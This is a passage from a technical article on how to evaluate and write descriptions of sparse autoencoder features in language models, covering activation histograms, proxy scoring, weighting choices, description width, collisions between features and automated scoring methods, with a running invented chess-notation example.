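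Some plots divide every activation by the feature's maximum, so the axis runs from 0 to 1. A feature that peaks at 0.3 then looks like one that peaks at 10, even if it contributes far less to the model's activity. The axis also depends on the single strongest token, as equal-width intervals do.

A cumulative curve avoids the choice of bins. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted soon after the paper, calls for a plot of the chance that a token activates a feature above X% of its maximum, for every X from 0 to 100. If computed over only the invented feature's active tokens, such a curve would show 40% of them above an activation of 1 and 10% above 5. Plotting raw activations on the horizontal axis would still avoid bins, and the curve would no longer depend on the maximum.

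### Colouring the bars with a proxy

To colour 10,000 tokens by whether they fit the description, a researcher needs a proxy. Bricken and colleagues score a string of text s by how much likelier it is in the described context than in the corpus at large:

score(s) = log( P(s | context) / P(s) )

A score above zero means the context makes the string more probable. Earlier tokens can contribute to a feature's activation, so the researchers try strings of different lengths that end at the token in question and keep the highest score. They estimate P(s) by multiplying the corpus frequencies of the tokens in s. How they estimate P(s | context) depends on the context.

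For Arabic script, the researchers use Bayes' rule to rewrite the ratio inside the logarithm as P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic). The numerator is easy to judge because Arabic characters have their own blocks in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. It is 1 if every character in the string is Arabic, and the researchers set it to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. The denominator is 0.13%, the share of training tokens in Arabic script. The score is therefore about +6.6 for a purely Arabic string and −16.4 for any other, which makes the proxy in effect a yes-or-no test. For tokens that hold only part of a character, the researchers instead sample occurrences of the token and count how often it belongs to Arabic script.

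With the bars coloured in this way, 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active are in Arabic script. The share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5. A precision of 25% is poor, but it is about 190 times the background rate of 0.13%, so even the faintest activations make it much more likely that the text is Arabic.

The coloured bars contain only active tokens, so they can't show what the feature misses. Bricken and colleagues therefore report the correlation between the feature's activation and the proxy over 40 million tokens, which is 0.74. In their random examples, the feature fails to fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic feature fires each time. When a character spans two tokens, the feature fires only on the second, and a different feature fires on the first.

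A correlation is a useful supplement to the coloured histogram but can't replace it, because features with very different precision and sensitivity can have the same correlation. For a rare feature, the correlation between "the feature is on" and "the context is present" is very nearly the square root of precision times sensitivity. For the invented chess feature, that is √(0.43 × 0.54), or 0.48. A feature with 92% precision and 25% sensitivity would also have a correlation of 0.48, as would one with 25% precision and 92% sensitivity. Using activation values instead of on and off would give strong activations more influence and raise the invented feature's correlation to about 0.55.

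### When the proxy is wrong

The DNA feature's histogram includes many weakly activating tokens that the proxy rejects. To check whether the feature is imprecise there, Bricken and colleagues took random examples at four activation levels, including zero, and separated those the proxy accepted from those it rejected. Where the feature and the proxy disagreed, the feature was right in all but two cases. The proxy wrongly rejects DNA with missing bases, just as it does DNA with spaces. The feature also fires on the punctuation before the sequence in "5'-TCT". That punctuation isn't DNA, but DNA should come next, and switching the feature off made the model's predictions of the following letters worse.

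In the only example shown where the proxy accepted a token but the feature was off, the text was real DNA, and the feature came on at the next token. So the feature is slightly less sensitive at the start of a sequence, which the researchers would have missed if they had looked only at tokens where the feature was active.

With base64, the proxy errs in the other direction. It gives each permitted character a probability of 1/64. Suppose eight hexadecimal digits, which use only 0 to 9 and A to F, split into four tokens that each make up one in 10,000 tokens in the corpus. Then P(s) is 10⁻¹⁶ and P(s | base64) is (1/64)⁸, or about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. The score is log 36, or 3.6, so the string passes as base64. A positive score shows only that the string looks more like random base64 than like average text. A hexadecimal proxy, with a probability of 1/16 for each digit, would give the same string a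 score of 14.7. Testing a string against the nearest competing contexts as well as average text would remove this kind of error.

The base64 feature's correlation with its proxy is only 0.38, partly because the proxy is broad and partly because the feature doesn't fire on certain single digits inside base64 strings, which another feature fires on. The Hebrew feature's correlation is 0.55 for similar reasons. Its proxy excludes the spaces and punctuation inside Hebrew text, so some strong activations look like errors, and a separate feature fires on the first token of many Hebrew characters that are split into several tokens.

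Reading a sample of disagreements also lets a researcher correct the histogram. Suppose a pattern-matcher coloured the histogram for the invented chess feature, and someone reads 50 of the 4,800 rejected tokens in the lowest band. Ten are moves in an older notation, such as P-K4, which the pattern doesn't cover. The share of chess in that band then rises from 20% to about 36%. Reading only rejected tokens can only raise the chess share, so the same person should also read 50 of the accepted ones, some of which might be map references or paper sizes.

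### Grading by a language model

Most descriptions don't have a proxy that anyone could write down. No character set picks out discussions of neuroscience. For four features of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activations of each feature against its description, on this scale:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The description is irrelevant to the whole passage, compared with ordinary internet text |
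| 1 | It is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the active token |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the active token, or related to the text around it |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the text that activates the feature |

They plotted how often each grade occurred at each level of activation, which shows more than an average grade would. An average of 1.5 could mean that every token is a borderline case, or that half are perfect and half are irrelevant. Anyone who reduces the grades to a single precision figure has to say which grades count as a fit. Counting only 3s can give a very different figure from counting both 2s and 3s, and the difference is likely to be largest among weak activations, where loosely related text is common.

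The grades were consistently high for all four features at strong activations and fell at weaker ones. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded weakly to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues chose these four features because their meanings were simple enough to grade reliably, and they say the four are not representative. They checked some of the grades by hand. They also graded randomly chosen features on the same scale, and these scored significantly higher than neurons in the preceding layer.

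Grading active tokens measures only precision. The researchers also did a small check of the Golden Gate feature's sensitivity, using the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages. The feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* proposes a broader check that would be almost as easy, which is to find every occurrence of the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" in a corpus and plot the feature's activations on it, including zeros.

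The critique is mainly about the feature's name. Its author argues that, by the paper's own grades, the median token that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge, and estimates from the look of the graph that the name fits less than 10% of the activations. The paper's feature browser groups examples by evenly spaced levels of activation, and the critique's author wants each group labeled with its share of all activations, such as "0.4% of activations". This is easy to do and sensible, since evenly spaced groups give the rare strong activations as much room on the page as the common weak ones.

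Templeton and colleagues had, in effect, already answered the critique by saying that very weak activations are probably not very meaningful and that the largest ones affect the model's behaviour most. A reader commenting on the critique proposes a middle position, measuring the share of the feature's total activation that comes from text about the bridge.

### Weighting each token by its activation

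A magnitude-weighted histogram applies that idea to every bin. Bricken and colleagues borrow it from research on vision models, under the name "expected value plot". It was useful there for neurons that detect curves in images, whose strong activations are so rare that they disappear from an ordinary plot. Each bar shows the bin's share of the feature's total activation, where f(t) is the activation on token t:

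share of bin b = Σ f(t) over tokens in b / Σ f(t) over all tokens

The older name refers to the feature's expected, or average, activation, which is a sum over bins. Each bin contributes the probability that an activation falls in it times the average activation inside it, and the bar shows that contribution as a share of the total. Zeros contribute nothing, so they no longer need separate treatment.

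For the invented chess feature, taking the midpoint of each band as its average activation gives totals of 3,000, 9,000 and 7,500:

| Activation | Share of active tokens | Share of total activation | Share of tokens that are chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 60% | 15% | 20% |
| 1 to 5 | 30% | 46% | 70% |
| 5 to 10 | 10% | 38% | 98% |

Chess notation makes up 43% of the active tokens by count and 73% when tokens are weighted by activation, (600 + 6,300 + 7,350) / 19,500. A real report should add up the actual activations instead of using band midpoints, because most tokens in a band are likely to lie below its midpoint.

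The weighted share equals the plain share multiplied by the average activation of the fitting tokens and divided by the average activation of all active tokens. For the invented feature, those averages are 3.33 and 1.95. The weighted share is higher whenever the fitting tokens are stronger than average, which is nearly always the case when someone has named the feature after its strongest examples. For the Arabic feature, Bricken and colleagues report that most of the total activation comes from Arabic script. That result was almost guaranteed, because 81% of the active tokens are in that script and the proportion is higher at high activations. The weighted share is informative when reported with the plain share, but on its own it usually makes the description seem to fit better than the plain share would.

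In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the scores of the possible next tokens is nearly proportional to its activation, so 73% would be the share of the feature's total effect on those scores that occurs on chess notation. Even then, a large effect on the scores can leave the prediction almost unchanged, because raising the score of a token that is already almost certain makes little difference. In a model with many layers, activation is only a rough guide to influence, so it would be better to switch the feature off on a sample of tokens from each bin, measure how much the predictions change, and use those changes as the weights.

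Weighting by the square of the activation is also reasonable if the purpose is to rebuild the model's activity, because leaving out a feature adds an error that grows roughly with that square. With this weighting, the invented feature is 88% chess. The same data can therefore give 43%, 73% or 88%, or 98% for the top band alone, so a percentage is close to meaningless unless the weighting is stated.

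The same contrast can apply across features. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which studies models fine-tuned to have a known quirk, reports both the fraction of firing features that are relevant to the quirk and the fraction of total activation that comes from those relevant features. Reporting both lets readers see whether a few strong features account for the result.

A weighted share is no use to someone who wants an alarm for chess notation and has to choose a threshold by its precision and sensitivity:

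| Invented chess feature counts as on above | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 54% |
| 1 | 77% | 39% |
| 5 | 98% | 12% |

No threshold makes this feature a good detector, though the weighted share of 73% might suggest otherwise.

### How the SAE shapes the weak end

The histogram's shape near zero depends partly on the SAE's activation function, the formula that switches features off. A ReLU sets negative values to zero but keeps positive values, however small, so the histogram extends down to zero, often with its tallest bar there.

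In a TopK SAE, whether a feature's value is kept depends on how strong the other features are. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, the SAE computes the ReLU values of 2,048 features and keeps only the 64 largest at each step. The average density therefore can't exceed 64/2,048, or 3.1%. The cutoff also changes from step to step. If the invented chess feature had a value of 2, the SAE would keep it where fewer than 64 other features were stronger and set it to zero everywhere else. The histogram therefore has fewer weak activations, though some remain, and a feature recorded as zero can have had a substantial response. A histogram of the values before the cut would include those responses.

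A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, keeps any value above it unchanged, and sets the rest to zero, so the histogram is empty between zero and the threshold. With a threshold of 1, the invented feature would lose its lowest band and have a precision of 77%, the same as if a ReLU feature's plot started at 1. But the cropped plot hides tokens on which the ReLU feature is active and contributes to the rebuilt activity, while the JumpReLU feature is off on those tokens. If a comparison finds that JumpReLU features are cleaner at the weak end, the thresholds may explain more of the difference than the features' meanings do.

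### Competing readings of weak activations

Studies often find that descriptions fit strong activations better than weak ones. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) cites early SAE work that found the same. Several explanations are possible, and they predict different things about the activations that don't fit.

Weak activations may be noise. Features outnumber dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles, and a strongly active feature slightly activates others with similar directions. If this is the cause, the weak examples that don't fit the feature's description should have no common subject, and removing those activations should do little harm. Templeton and colleagues found some evidence for this: setting small activations to zero made features more specific at the weak end without making the reconstruction of the model's activity substantially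 worse.

The slight misalignment that Bricken and colleagues suspect would look different, because the misfits should keep sharing the same subject and their activations should rise with the strength of that subject. If the invented chess feature's encoder were tilted by 10 degrees towards a direction for short alphanumeric codes, a token with a chess strength of 10 would still activate the feature at about 9.8. A part number with a code strength of 10 and no chess would activate it at about 1.7.

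The weak activations may also be meaningful. A low activation could represent low confidence, or a feature could respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ones. Templeton and colleagues found that the Golden Gate feature fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. A feature for transit infrastructure fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts, which are loosely related to tunnels. The description could also be slightly wrong, and a broader one might fit the whole range.

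For the script features, the evidence is mixed. The Hebrew feature's weak activations fall especially on other languages with non-Latin scripts, which fits a tilted direction or a broader meaning better than noise. But Bricken and colleagues found the Arabic feature's counterpart in a second model, trained on the same data from a different random start, and the counterpart was more specific at activations between 0 and 1. We would expect the original feature's weak activations to recur if they reflected a real secondary meaning, so at least some of them are probably accidents of training.

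Weak activations that look meaningless may still matter, according to the comment under the critique of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, because several faintly active features might together represent something, such as an error in code, that none of them represents alone. One feature's histogram can't rule this out. Setting only the weak activations to zero and measuring how much worse the model's predictions get would at least show whether they matter.

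### Measuring the distance between distributions

A coloured histogram tests one description of one feature. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, start from texts with known labels and measure how differently a neuron or feature responds to each label. One of their datasets consists of news stories in four classes: world, sports, business and science. For each class they estimate the distribution of the feature's activations. They then compare the entropy H, a measure of spread in bits, of an equal mixture of the k distributions with the average entropy of the separate ones:

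JSD = H(mixture) − average of H(each class)

D = √(JSD / log₂ k)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and D is 0 if all the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For example, there might be two classes, sports and business stories, and two bins, weak and strong. If 90% of sports stories fall in the strong bin and 90% of business stories fall in the weak one, the mixture has an entropy of 1 bit and each class has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so JSD is 0.53 and D is 0.73.

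A layer's concept separability score is the average of D over that layer. For Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, the score on the news stories was 0.366 for the model's own neurons, 0.650 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.709 for one with about 65,000. SAEs scored higher than neurons on all five datasets. Across models and datasets, the score correlated at 0.77 with how selectively the researchers could remove a concept by partly suppressing activations, and at 0.66 when they silenced whole neurons. This is some evidence that the shape of the distributions matters, but the data pool neurons and SAEs, and the general gap between the two could produce much of the correlation.

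A feature whose activations all come from a single class automatically scores 1, which complicates the comparison with neurons. This is reasonable for a feature that fires on hundreds of sports stories and no others, but a feature that fires on just one story gets the same score, and SAEs have many rare features. If 45% of the smaller SAE's features scored 1 in this way and the rest were no better than neurons, the average would already be 0.65. Reporting how many features received the automatic score, and how many texts each fired on, would show whether this matters.

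Under this score, a difference in strength also counts as a difference in meaning. A feature that always activates at 2 on business stories and 8 on sports stories gets a perfect 1. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this, and argue that such a feature may still have a single meaning, since readers can tell from its activation which concept is present. The description "sports" would then be true only above some activation, which the report would have to give.

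The choice of datasets also affects the conclusions. The published paper finds that larger dictionaries consistently separate concepts better. An earlier version (Fereidouni et al., 2025) included two sentiment datasets, which the published version replaced with word-level ones. On the sentiment dataset SST-2, the score fell from 0.386 to 0.219 when the dictionary grew from about 16,000 features to 65,000. Both sentiment datasets had only two classes, so the advantage of larger dictionaries may depend on how many concepts there are to separate.

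## Writing the description: what it asserts and how narrow it should be

The colours in an activation histogram depend on the wording of the description, because the wording determines which tokens fit. "Chess", "chess notation" and "a capture move in chess notation" would each colour the histogram of the invented chess feature differently. Each description is a hypothesis about where the feature fires and where it doesn't, and it should be definite enough that someone could look for text that would refute it.

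### Three descriptions of one feature

All three descriptions predict that the invented feature fires on "Nxe5", which means that a knight captures a piece on the square e5, so passages like it can't help anyone choose between the descriptions, however many a report prints. The predictions differ for "Nf3", a knight move without a capture, and for "the bishop retreats" in an article on chess. The capture description is wrong if the feature regularly fires on moves like "Nf3", and "chess" is wrong if it regularly stays off on phrases like "the bishop retreats". "Chess notation" is wrong if the feature stays off on most ordinary moves, or fires just as readily on map references such as "B4".

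One exception rarely settles the matter, since few features match any description perfectly, so the comparison has to use rates. Suppose that the 100-million-token corpus, on which the invented feature is active 10,000 times, contains these tokens:

| Description | Tokens that fit | Active tokens that fit | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 50,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 10% |
| Chess notation | 8,000 | 4,280 | 43% | 54% |
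| Capture move in chess notation | 2,000 | 1,200 | 12% | 60% |

Broadening a description can never lower its precision, so someone who looks only at active tokens will tend to choose broad descriptions. Only measuring sensitivity counters this tendency.

A writer can choose the width by comparing how often the feature fires on either side of each possible boundary. The invented feature fires on 60% of captures and 51% of other moves (3,080 of 6,000), so whether a move is a capture makes little difference to how often it fires. It fires on only 1.7% of chess text outside notation (720 of 42,000 tokens). The rate drops sharply at the edge of notation, so the description should stop there. If the feature fired on 95% of captures and 2% of other moves, the narrow description would be right.

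Lamsiyah and colleagues add that a test should hold constant what the description is about and vary what it treats as irrelevant. For example, German players write "Sf3" for "Nf3" because their word for the knight is *Springer*. A feature for chess notation should still activate on "Sf3", but a feature for "the letter N before a square" need not.

### Pressure towards broad and narrow wording

Published descriptions of the same feature can differ a good deal in breadth. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which generates descriptions from decoder directions, compares its descriptions with those on Neuronpedia, a public database of features. Neuronpedia describes one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new method describes it as "forever". The token that activates the feature most strongly is consistently "forever", which favours the narrower description. Deciding between them would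 require the feature's activations on "eternal" and "enduring", which a list of the strongest examples is unlikely to include.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also trains a language model to describe a feature from its decoder direction. The model first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's descriptions. It then writes six candidates for each feature, and another language model writes four texts from each candidate. The researchers score each candidate by how strongly its texts activate the feature, and train the first model to prefer high-scoring candidates over plausible ones that score lower. They do this twice.

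The trained explainer's descriptions can be much more specific than Neuronpedia's. Neuronpedia describes one feature as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", and a text written from that description produced zero activation. The trained explainer named the programming language Dart and several of its libraries, and a text that mentioned them activated the feature at 136, above Neuronpedia's recorded maximum of 81. This is good evidence that those names activate the feature, but it doesn't show that the feature is inactive on other programming languages. He and colleagues also chose this case as an illustration.

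Training on activation also biases descriptions towards being narrow. *SAEExplainer* measures, among other things, how many of ten sentences written from a description push the feature above half its recorded maximum. For the invented chess feature, "a knight captures on e5" might score ten out of ten while covering a tiny fraction of the feature's active tokens. When He et al. increased the number of candidates from two to six to ten, the written sentences activated the feature more often, but the descriptions became worse at identifying the feature's effect on the model's output. The researchers suggest that selecting for high activation narrows the meaning. So a test based on generated text needs a companion test on active tokens drawn from the whole activation range.

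### What triggers a feature and what it does

A description can cover the text that makes a feature fire (an input description) or how the feature changes what the model writes (an output description). *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the two differ widely. The feature fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would convey alone.

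They obtain output descriptions in two ways. Vocabulary projection multiplies the feature's decoder direction d, after a rescaling step, by the matrix W that the model uses to turn its final activity into a score for every token:

scores = W · LayerNorm(d)

Vocabulary projection scores tokens with a single matrix multiplication and needs no input text. An explainer model then summarises the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The other method, TokenChange, fixes the feature at a high value while the model reads 32 random prompts, and records which tokens' scores change most on average. A report should name the method it used, because TokenChange intervenes on the running model, whereas vocabulary projection only reads its weights.

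Gur-Arieh and colleagues test descriptions of what activates a feature and descriptions of how it affects the model's output. For the first kind, a language model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. For the second kind, the researchers amplify the feature and two random features, one at a time, and collect a set of texts from the model each time. A judge model then tries to pick the set that matches the description, and would be right a third of the time by guessing.

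For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 86% of the descriptions written from strongly activating text passed the input test, compared with 71% of those from vocabulary projection and 74% of those from TokenChange. The order was generally reversed on the output test, across several models and for both neurons and SAE features. Combining the sources usually did best on both tests. The input test is lenient, so a pass doesn't show that a description has the right width. "Chess" would pass for the invented feature even if only one of the five chess sentences contained a move, as long as the other five sentences didn't activate the feature.

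The researchers also compared input and output descriptions by hand for 100 SAE features whose descriptions had passed both tests. In 41% of cases the two were similar. In 23% the output description was a broader version of the input one, and in another 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. A reader who mistakes an unlabelled input description for an output description, or the reverse, will therefore often be misled. For example, the invented feature might fire on chess moves and promote move numbers. Someone who amplified it to get an essay on chess would get move numbers instead. Two short fields, "fires on" and "promotes", prevent this confusion, and it is better to leave one blank than to fill it with the other's description.

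Two features can also have different triggers and nearly the same effect. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding and describe a pair in an SAE trained on the small language model Pythia-160M. One feature fires on "the", the other on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in the sample, and seven times together, but their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. The researchers added each direction to the model's activity in 18 prompts where both features were off. Each raised the score of the word "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of 0.94. This is one pair, chosen as a case study, but it shows how features with seemingly unrelated input descriptions could look like duplicates if described by their outputs.

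### Recording doubts, exceptions and several meanings

A report should express confidence in a description by stating the test the description passed and the result, because "high confidence" is hard to check. For the invented feature, this could be "above an activation of 5, 49 of 50 unseen active tokens were chess notation". The report should also give a count for each exception, such as "also fires on product codes, 6 of 50 random active tokens".

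Even expert annotators need space to qualify their labels. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalyses 722 features that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand for earlier work. The labels average three words, but the annotators added notes to 70 features, and 39 of those notes contain hedges such as "mostly", "sometimes" or "except". In one note, the annotator wrote that the feature is active mainly on the objects of prepositional phrases and added "not sure if spurious". A database that keeps only the short label loses this information.

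Some features need more than one description, and *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) proposes a way to find them. For each neuron or feature, the method takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% by average activation, sorts them by meaning into five clusters, and has a language model label each cluster. The similarity of the five labels indicates whether the feature has one meaning or several. For a GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier researchers had called possibly monosemantic, the method produced labels as different as quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

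The benchmark score is the chance that text written from a description activates the neuron more strongly than control text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 and a rival method's single description scored 0.64. But the five averaged 0.65, and the best of five descriptions borrowed from other neurons also scored 0.65. Picking the best of five therefore accounts for a good part of the advantage, but not all of it. On SAE features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, even the best of five scored 0.54, compared with 0.58 for a single description written from activating text, vocabulary projection and TokenChange combined. The method always makes five clusters and can't find a meaning that occurs only at weak activations.

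A report that lists several meanings for a feature should give the share of active tokens that fits each one and the share that fits none. Adding another "or" to a description can only raise its precision, so a report should add a meaning only after showing that the feature fires on most text of that kind.

Having several meanings may be a bigger problem for the features that supply the most activation. Under Zhang and Wang's atomic interpretable unit framework, an SAE's features should correspond one to one with concepts, cover all the relevant concepts, and include no dead features, with few enough active on any one input for a person to follow. To test whether a feature has a single meaning, they show a judge model its description and three passages with low, medium and high activation, and ask it to rank them. Guessing gets the full order right one time in six. The judge was right 61.8%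 of the time for the quarter of features that supply the largest share of activation, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, but 65% of the SAEs showed it, and it also appeared in experiments with artificial data, where the true concepts are known. In real models, a feature could also score low because its single meaning is hard to put into words, so a low score is a reason to look for further meanings but doesn't prove that they exist.

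When a report lists a feature as "no description found", it should state whether nobody tried to write one, no text activated the feature, the activating passages had no visible pattern, or a proposed description failed its test. *Follow the Features* (2026), which uses SAE features to select training data, shows how uneven public records can be. Of the four features its method ranked highest, three had no activation records on Neuronpedia. One of those three also had no description, and nobody could check the descriptions of the other two. The fourth feature had both, but its strongest examples were spaces before numbers and the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's", which did not clearly match the description.

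Failing to find text that activates a feature doesn't prove that none exists. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma 2 features that Neuronpedia listed as dead, and built prompts from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds, and 9% of those from the MLP layers. In 73% of the successes, the prompt was only a start-of-text marker and one token. Ordinary text doesn't look like that, so such a feature may still be inactive in normal use. "Inactive on 10 million tokens of web text" would be a more accurate entry than "dead".

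### When many features share one description

A description can be true of a feature and still fail to identify it, because it is equally true of others. McCann calls this descriptive collision. The 722 hand-labelled features have only 235 different labels, and 593 features (82.1%) share a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" is the label of 101 features, at 18 places in two language models.

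McCann measures the loss in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer that halves the possibilities. Picking out one of N equally likely features takes log₂ N bits, which is 9.50 for 722 features. A reader who knows that the label is a still has to choose among the nₐ features that carry it, which takes another log₂ nₐ bits. The average over all features is

remaining bits = Σₐ (nₐ / N) log₂ nₐ

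In an invented dictionary of eight features, four labelled "chess" and four with unique labels, identifying a feature takes 3 bits. The "chess" label leaves 2 bits unresolved and the unique labels leave none, so on average 1 bit remains. For the 722 features, the labels supply an average of 6.65 bits, or 70% of what is needed. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features. The uncertainty varies widely, since 129 features have unique labels, while "plural nouns" supplies only 2.84 bits and leaves 6.66.

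Some of this is harmless, because a report normally states the layer and the part of the model that a feature comes from, and the same concept may well occur at several layers. But naming one of 18 places can supply at most log₂ 18, or 4.2 bits, so a reader would still need at least 2.5 more bits to identify the right "plural nouns" feature.

The 82.1% isn't a reliable estimate for SAEs in general, because many of the most common labels concern singular and plural forms, and the annotators seem to have concentrated on that area of grammar. McCann expects machine-written descriptions to collide even more but did not measure them. Counting identical strings also misses near-synonyms such as "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases). The preprint gives a total of 722 annotations, but 470 and 277 with one duplicate make 746.

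The usual automated scores can't detect collision, because they check a description against one feature at a time. Two features that fire on the same texts and share a description get the same score. McCann proposes finding the features that fire on the texts most similar to the target feature's, then asking a judge model to use the description to tell passages that activate only the target from passages that activate only one of these neighbours. A description that fits both equally well would score about 0.5. He has not yet run this test. He also suggests dividing an ordinary score by the number of features with the same description. This takes little compute but is easy to evade, since adding one meaningless word makes a description unique.

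The practical remedy is to name the most similar features and say what sets this one apart. For the invented chess feature, the entry could read: "Chess moves in game records. Feature B fires on the move numbers, and feature C on moves quoted in commentary." The search for similar features should use both firing patterns and decoder directions. A search by firing patterns alone would probably miss Zhang and Wang's pair of features for "the" and possessives, which share about 2% of their active tokens. Such near-duplicates do the most harm among the features with the largest share of activation, and they are also most common there. Zhang and Wang found that, in the median SAE, the top quarter of features by share of activation had 1.64 times as many partners with a decoder cosine similarity above 0.7 as the average active feature.

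*SAEExplainer* includes a collision test that doesn't depend on identical wording. He and colleagues took 2,000 features from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which make about two million pairs, and picked out the tenth of pairs whose decoder directions were least alike. They then counted how many of these had descriptions among the most similar tenth:

| Source of descriptions | Distant pairs with very similar descriptions | Average similarity of descriptions in distant pairs |
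|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default | 15.92% | 0.475 |
| Neuronpedia with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.66% | 0.406 |
| SAEExplainer | 3.74% | 0.383 |

The default descriptions do worse than the 10% that the middle column would show if the descriptions had nothing to do with the decoder directions. One of them is "technical terms related to web development and design", for a feature that SAEExplainer describes as HTML and CSS elements. Another is "technical terms related to databases and software development", for a feature that SAEExplainer describes as code for setting up databases.

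The comparison somewhat favours SAEExplainer, because its explainer receives the decoder directions that the test uses to decide which features are different. Similar descriptions for features with distant decoder directions also aren't always mistakes. Decoder directions determine effects, and two features with different effects can have the same trigger, in which case their input descriptions should match.

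### Can a feature be interpretable without a sentence?

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose question whether an interpretable feature needs a description. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell passages that activate it from passages that don't. A score based on a description depends on the writer's skill as well as the quality of the feature, and some patterns may be easy to recognise but hard to put into words.

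Their main method is intruder detection. A person or a language model sees five passages of 32 tokens and tries to pick out the one that doesn't activate the feature. The other four come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range. The intruder activates other features, and has randomly chosen tokens highlighted so that the markings don't give it away. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. On 105 features from SAEs trained on a small model, SmolLM2 135M, people found the intruder 64% of the time, and 78% when the passages came from the strongest tenth. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The people tested were the authors, which is a weakness, although their scores correlated at 0.83 with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

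The test penalises mixed features. If a feature had two equally common meanings, all four activating passages would share a meaning only one time in eight. Half the time, three would share one meaning and the fourth would look as much like an intruder as the real one.

Example embedding, their faster method, replaces the judge with a small model that turns each passage into a vector. It checks whether a new activating passage lies closer to the other activating passages than to the inactive ones, and the reverse for a new inactive passage. Its scores correlated with the human intruder scores at 0.42 before the researchers fine-tuned the small model and at 0.78 after. They fine-tuned it on about 300 features that had already scored above 0.7 on two description-based tests, so the method isn't entirely independent of descriptions.

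The results also favor descriptions more than the argument does. Fuzzing, the description-based test of marked tokens, correlated with the human scores at 0.77, almost the same as example embedding, while detection correlated at only 0.48. A poor test of a description can therefore make a feature look less interpretable than it is, but a good test lost very little on these features.

Without a description, a reader learns that the passages have something in common but not what it is. The invented chess feature could score highly on Paulo and Belrose's intruder test whether it responds to chess, to notation or to captures, because an unrelated intruder would be easy to spot in each case. The person who spots the intruder presumably has some hypothesis about the feature, but unless it is written down, nobody else can test it on new text, compare it with a neighbouring feature or argue that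 it is wrong. Readers also can't use intruder scores to search a dictionary of 100,000 features for chess.

The intruder test is most useful when a feature has no description or its description has failed. A feature with 90% intruder accuracy and no working description deserves another attempt at one, while a feature at 20% may have no pattern that people can see in its passages. A report can label these cases "recognisable but not yet described" and "no pattern found", and print the passages so that readers can look for a pattern themselves.

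## Scoring a description and reporting how stable the score is

A score measures how well a feature's behaviour can be predicted from its written description. People can do the scoring, or a language model can try to make the predictions. Either way, the score also depends on the test passages and the judge.

### Human ratings

The rater in the blinded study by Bricken and colleagues used a six-step rubric. The rater first forms an interpretation from the feature's activations at all strengths and from the tokens that the feature most promotes. The other five steps give points:

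| What the rater judges | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0 to 3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0 to 5 |
| How well the promoted tokens fit it | 0 to 3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, whether their effects are clearly separate in size from those of the tokens that do | 0 or 1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0 to 3 |

The points add up to 15, but the highest possible total is 14. The one-point item applies only if some promoted tokens don't fit, and in that case the item above it can't get full marks. A feature can reach 14 with no misfits among its promoted tokens (3 + 0) or with a few that are clearly separate (2 + 1). Printing the item scores as well as the total shows which case applies.

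No item covers text on which the feature should fire but doesn't. The top activation interval of the invented chess feature could score 14 even though the feature is off on 46% of chess notation. The rater also judges their own interpretation, so a high total shows only that someone could make sense of the feature. To test someone else's published description, the rater has to start from its text. Paulo and colleagues gave people descriptions and passages and asked them to choose one of four grades, from "not related to the text" to "describes the activation of the tokens".

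### Four automated scores

In automated scoring, a scoring model uses the description to make predictions about test passages. The scoring model may be the explainer model in a new conversation.

In simulation, the scoring model reads the description and some passages without their activations, and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations p and the real ones a:

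r = cov(p, a) / (sd(p) × sd(a))

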